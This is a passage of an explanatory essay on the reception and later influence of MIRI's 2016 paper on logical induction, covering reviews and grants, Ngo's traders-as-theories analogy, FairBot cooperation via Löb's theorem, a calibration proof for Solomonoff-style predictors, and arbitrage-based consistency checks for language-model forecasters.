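Yuan's post appeared on the n-Category Café, a blog read mainly by mathematicians, a week after MIRI's announcement and drew 25 comments. Yuan hoped that logical induction would clarify informal probabilistic arguments about conjectures, such as Boklan and Conway's case that mathematicians already know every Fermat prime (a prime of the form 2^(2^n) + 1). Christiano and colleagues later proposed heuristic estimators for such arguments.

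In the same discussion, Corfield quoted the mathematician John Morgan on a hard case, the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Independent evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them of both. Mike Shulman found Benson-Tilsen's answer about analogies interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies come as two matching lists of statements that a fast program could write out. Benson-Tilsen agreed and gave a more general answer. If mathematicians make their creative leaps by some mental procedure, then presumably some fast program can use the same procedure to trade, and the inductor's prices must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. That answer is fair in principle, but it doesn't establish when the prices would catch up.

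Complexity theorists had their own starting point for studying logical uncertainty. Terence Tao pointed to the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to model it with a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory, which Tao said did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. An anonymous reviewer had already complained that MIRI's earlier work ignored related research on proof complexity, in which simplified versions of hard problems yield something like probabilities.

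The reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) had read *Inductive Coherence*, the April paper on logical relations, and not logical induction itself. Their objections are still a useful test of how far MIRI had moved by September. One reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. Logical induction's 10% probability for each possible value of a remote digit of π doesn't qualify, because earlier MIRI algorithms could already learn frequencies of that kind. Logical induction added a single algorithm that both learns such frequencies and respects logical relations between claims. Another reviewer asked why the paper's properties were the right ones to want. Garrabrant and colleagues could now reply that a long list of properties follows from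 one betting condition.

The remaining objections apply to logical induction too. Someone who has to decide soon has no assurance that today's probability is close to its limit. When the axioms don't settle a sentence, it is unclear what kind of uncertainty the limit measures. An internal reviewer added that a system could meet the April paper's standard and still be temporarily certain of something it had not proved. The reviewer preferred research that had found and fixed a fault in a running system, such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is.

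Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it made the larger grant largely because a machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but described someone with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the same area.

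Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, though one expert's review gave it better grounds for thinking the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. The announcement doesn't give the expert's reasons.

The short version of the paper appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues left out the proofs for lack of space and referred readers to the long version. In February 2018, Adrià Garriga Alonso presented the 2016 paper to a seminar on safe AI in Cambridge University's engineering department. The short paper and the talk explained the theory to new audiences but did not apply it.

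### What its authors hoped for

Critch asks in his slides how anyone can reason about a highly capable AI system before it exists. One can assume that the system chooses well and apply rational choice theory, or assume that it learns well and apply probability theory. Neither theory describes how a system with limited computing time would work out the implications of what it has already seen.

Critch illustrates the gap with three probabilities that all start at 10%, with no new evidence arriving in any case. The chance that a ten-sided die shows a 7 stays at 10% however long one thinks. With a snapshot of the die, that chance might rise to 15% after a day's thought and 16% in the limit. The chance that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might fall to 1% after a day and to 0 in the limit.

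Critch expected the theory to be most useful in economics and game theory, where the standard results assume logically omniscient participants. The slides list Nash equilibria, the welfare theorems about competitive markets, Coase's theorem about bargaining, the value of information, and several theorems on mechanism design, the study of rules for auctions, votes and similar procedures.

This hope has gone furthest in game theory. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a theorem about repeated games between learners with limited computing power, although they had to replace the market with an auction. Pettigrew's treatment of the value of logical information owes more to Hacking and Good than to logical induction. Comparable work is hard to find for Coase's theorem, the welfare theorems or mechanism design.

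The slides also record that Critch had not expected logical induction to be "solved" in this way for at least a decade, and now thought that decision theory and counterpossible questions might be solved with the same approach. The next year, Garrabrant published the two obstacles to a decision theory based on logical inductors. Later work has got around parts of them, but progress has been much slower than that first success suggested.

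In the TARK version, Garrabrant and colleagues hoped for tools that would give AI scientists new statistical guarantees, for example about a system that reasons about its own beliefs or the behaviour of programs. The Alignment Research Center has since obtained a guarantee for estimating the average output of one simple type of neural network. Its method tracks correlations through the network's layers and doesn't use a market, as logical induction does.

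### Theories as traders

Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction in their June 2026 paper, although philosophers who want computable probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic would seem to be natural readers of the 2016 paper. They write that there is "still no fully satisfying framework" for studying computable priors over such languages, and they cite Gaifman's view that the conflict between a rich language and accessible probabilities is an important and neglected problem. The omission may therefore be due more to the size of the field than to the merits of the theory.

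Richard Ngo found a use for logical induction in the philosophy of science, after first dismissing it. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo (2024) argued that giving probabilities to statements that are simply true or false works only in restricted domains. Ngo thought it better to judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, and criticised logical induction in passing for concentrating on statements. Ngo later withdrew the criticism after noticing that logical induction's traders behave much like scientific theories.

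A scientific theory, like a trader, doesn't have to predict everything. Physicists accept conservation of energy even though it implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Several traders can also be right at once about different subjects, new traders keep joining, and those that predict well gain influence.

The analogy fails if one reads a trader's wealth as a measure of its truth. If a trader with $100 could split its money among a hundred near-copies of itself, each copy would be about as close to the truth but would have only $1. A trader also earns most by betting against the consensus, so a contrarian who is occasionally right may end up richer than a conformist who is right more often. And in LIA, the starting weights depend on an arbitrary numbering.

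LIA also has no way to repair a theory. When scientists correct one mistake in an otherwise successful theory, the corrected version keeps most of the credit. In LIA, the corrected version is a separate program further down the list, and it starts with a small weight and no track record. Ngo suggested letting traders donate money to one another or invest in new traders, but wasn't sure whether this would add something important or only clutter. These are research proposals, and no new theorems support them yet.

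### Programs that predict each other

Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians that appeared in September 2026, introduces logical induction through FairBot. This program plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's source code, and it cooperates if it can find a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem of Martin Löb's, which says that if arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will eventually find what it needs and cooperate. This can be proved in arithmetic from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic also proves φ.

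FairBot ignores any evidence short of proof, however strong. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" while it continues to search for a proof. The survey presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of what probabilities such an agent should have, and explains the criterion in two sentences. It doesn't work out how two agents who acted on those prices would play. Garrabrant's example of the agent that keeps taking the $5 shows that this step is not routine. Levine next poses an open problem about Löb's theorem instead, which is how much longer the proof of φ can be than the proof of "if φ is provable, then φ".

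The same survey reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the theory of programs like FairBot in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They also automated the writing of proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. Their work covers a related theory, not logical induction.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google, takes a Bayesian approach to mutual prediction. It describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates.

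The agents' predictions are sure to converge to the truth only if the true world is among the hypotheses they consider, which is difficult to ensure because that world contains other agents considering equally many hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. They take the idea of embedded agency, that an agent should model itself as part of the world it reasons about, from Demski and Garrabrant. Their agents use Solomonoff's prior, extended to worlds that contain such agents, instead of a logical inductor's market. A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own predictions, and it is an ordinary program that needs no oracle. But the oracle gives the agents the standard Bayesian guarantee of convergence.

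### A borrowed definition

Kusum's August 2026 paper on reflective oracles borrows a function from *Logical Induction* that replaces a sharp cutoff with a gradual one. For example, a test of forecasts between 65% and 75% can give full weight to those near 70% and gradually less to those nearer the edges. Garrabrant and colleagues needed this function because their traders' orders had to be continuous. Kusum uses it to show that a version of Solomonoff's predictor is well calibrated.

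The proof uses a rival hypothesis where logical induction uses a trader. Suppose the predictor keeps forecasting 70% for events that happen 80% of the time. The rival copies the predictor, except that it gives 80.5% whenever the predictor gives 70%. Each of these events that happens multiplies the evidence for the rival over the predictor by 0.805/0.7 = 1.15, and each that doesn't multiplies it by 0.195/0.3 = 0.65. After 1,000 such forecasts, with 800 of the events happening, the evidence would favour the rival by more than 100 billion to one. But the evidence can never favour any hypothesis in the predictor's class by more than a fixed factor, so the error cannot go on forever.

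Kusum compares the result with its counterpart for logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error converges to zero when a fast program can check each answer before the next prediction. If nothing is known about when answers arrive, they prove only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Kusum's predictor always sees each outcome before the next forecast, and its average error converges to zero on every sequence, as long as the total weight of the tested forecasts grows without limit. The two theories therefore give similar calibration guarantees, but Kusum's proof doesn't use a market or the logical induction criterion.

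### Charging language models for inconsistency

Betting against inconsistent probabilities has also become a way to test language models. Researchers must wait years to score a model's forecast of an event in 2028, but they can check immediately whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such inconsistencies by how much an arbitrageur could earn from them.

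Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. Treat these forecasts as prices in a market that pays a trader according to the logarithm of the price change. An arbitrageur can move the prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%, and gain about one cent whoever wins. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the guaranteed gain would be nearly six cents, because a small change in probability near 0 or 100% means a large change in the odds. A pair of forecasts fails the test if the arbitrageur can guarantee a gain of at least one cent.

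Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. The events all fell after the tested models' training data ended, and the answers were known by September 2024. The researchers used these questions to build groups of logically related questions for ten consistency checks. They gave most of the forecasters 5,000 groups, asking each question separately. They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities. A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

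| Check | Requirement | Correlation with error (sites / news) | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini (sites / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 0.51 / 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
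| All ten | | 0.62 / 0.49 | |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, models that did better on the negation check tended to forecast less accurately. General ability may also explain some of the link between consistency and accuracy. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their forecasting errors, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. There were also few forecasters, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence that consistency can be used as a proxy for accuracy.

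The researchers then tried to improve a forecaster by arbitrage. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, found the consistent prices an arbitrageur would move the answers to, and returned the corrected answer. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

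Even after the program corrects a model's answers, they can still fail the consistency check it used to correct them. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting each question against the next one gives about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, so they still disagree. LIA avoids this by setting all its prices together, which takes far more computation.

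The lack of improvement in accuracy fits the theory of logical induction. Arbitrage between open questions can make probabilities consistent with one another, but making them accurate also requires bets that are eventually settled. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. A logical inductor couldn't keep doing this, because its traders also bet on claims that the deductive process later settles, and they would profit from any pattern that the forecasts ignored.

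Despite this similarity, Paleka and colleagues do not cite the 2016 paper, even though one of them, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, also co-wrote the paper on betting on unverifiable claims that discusses logical induction. They built their checks on a framework by Fluri and colleagues, and for the market they cite the economist Robin Hanson. Their work and the 2016 paper both draw on the older idea of the Dutch book. They also released 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028. Until the answers are known, forecasts on these questions can be tested only for consistency.
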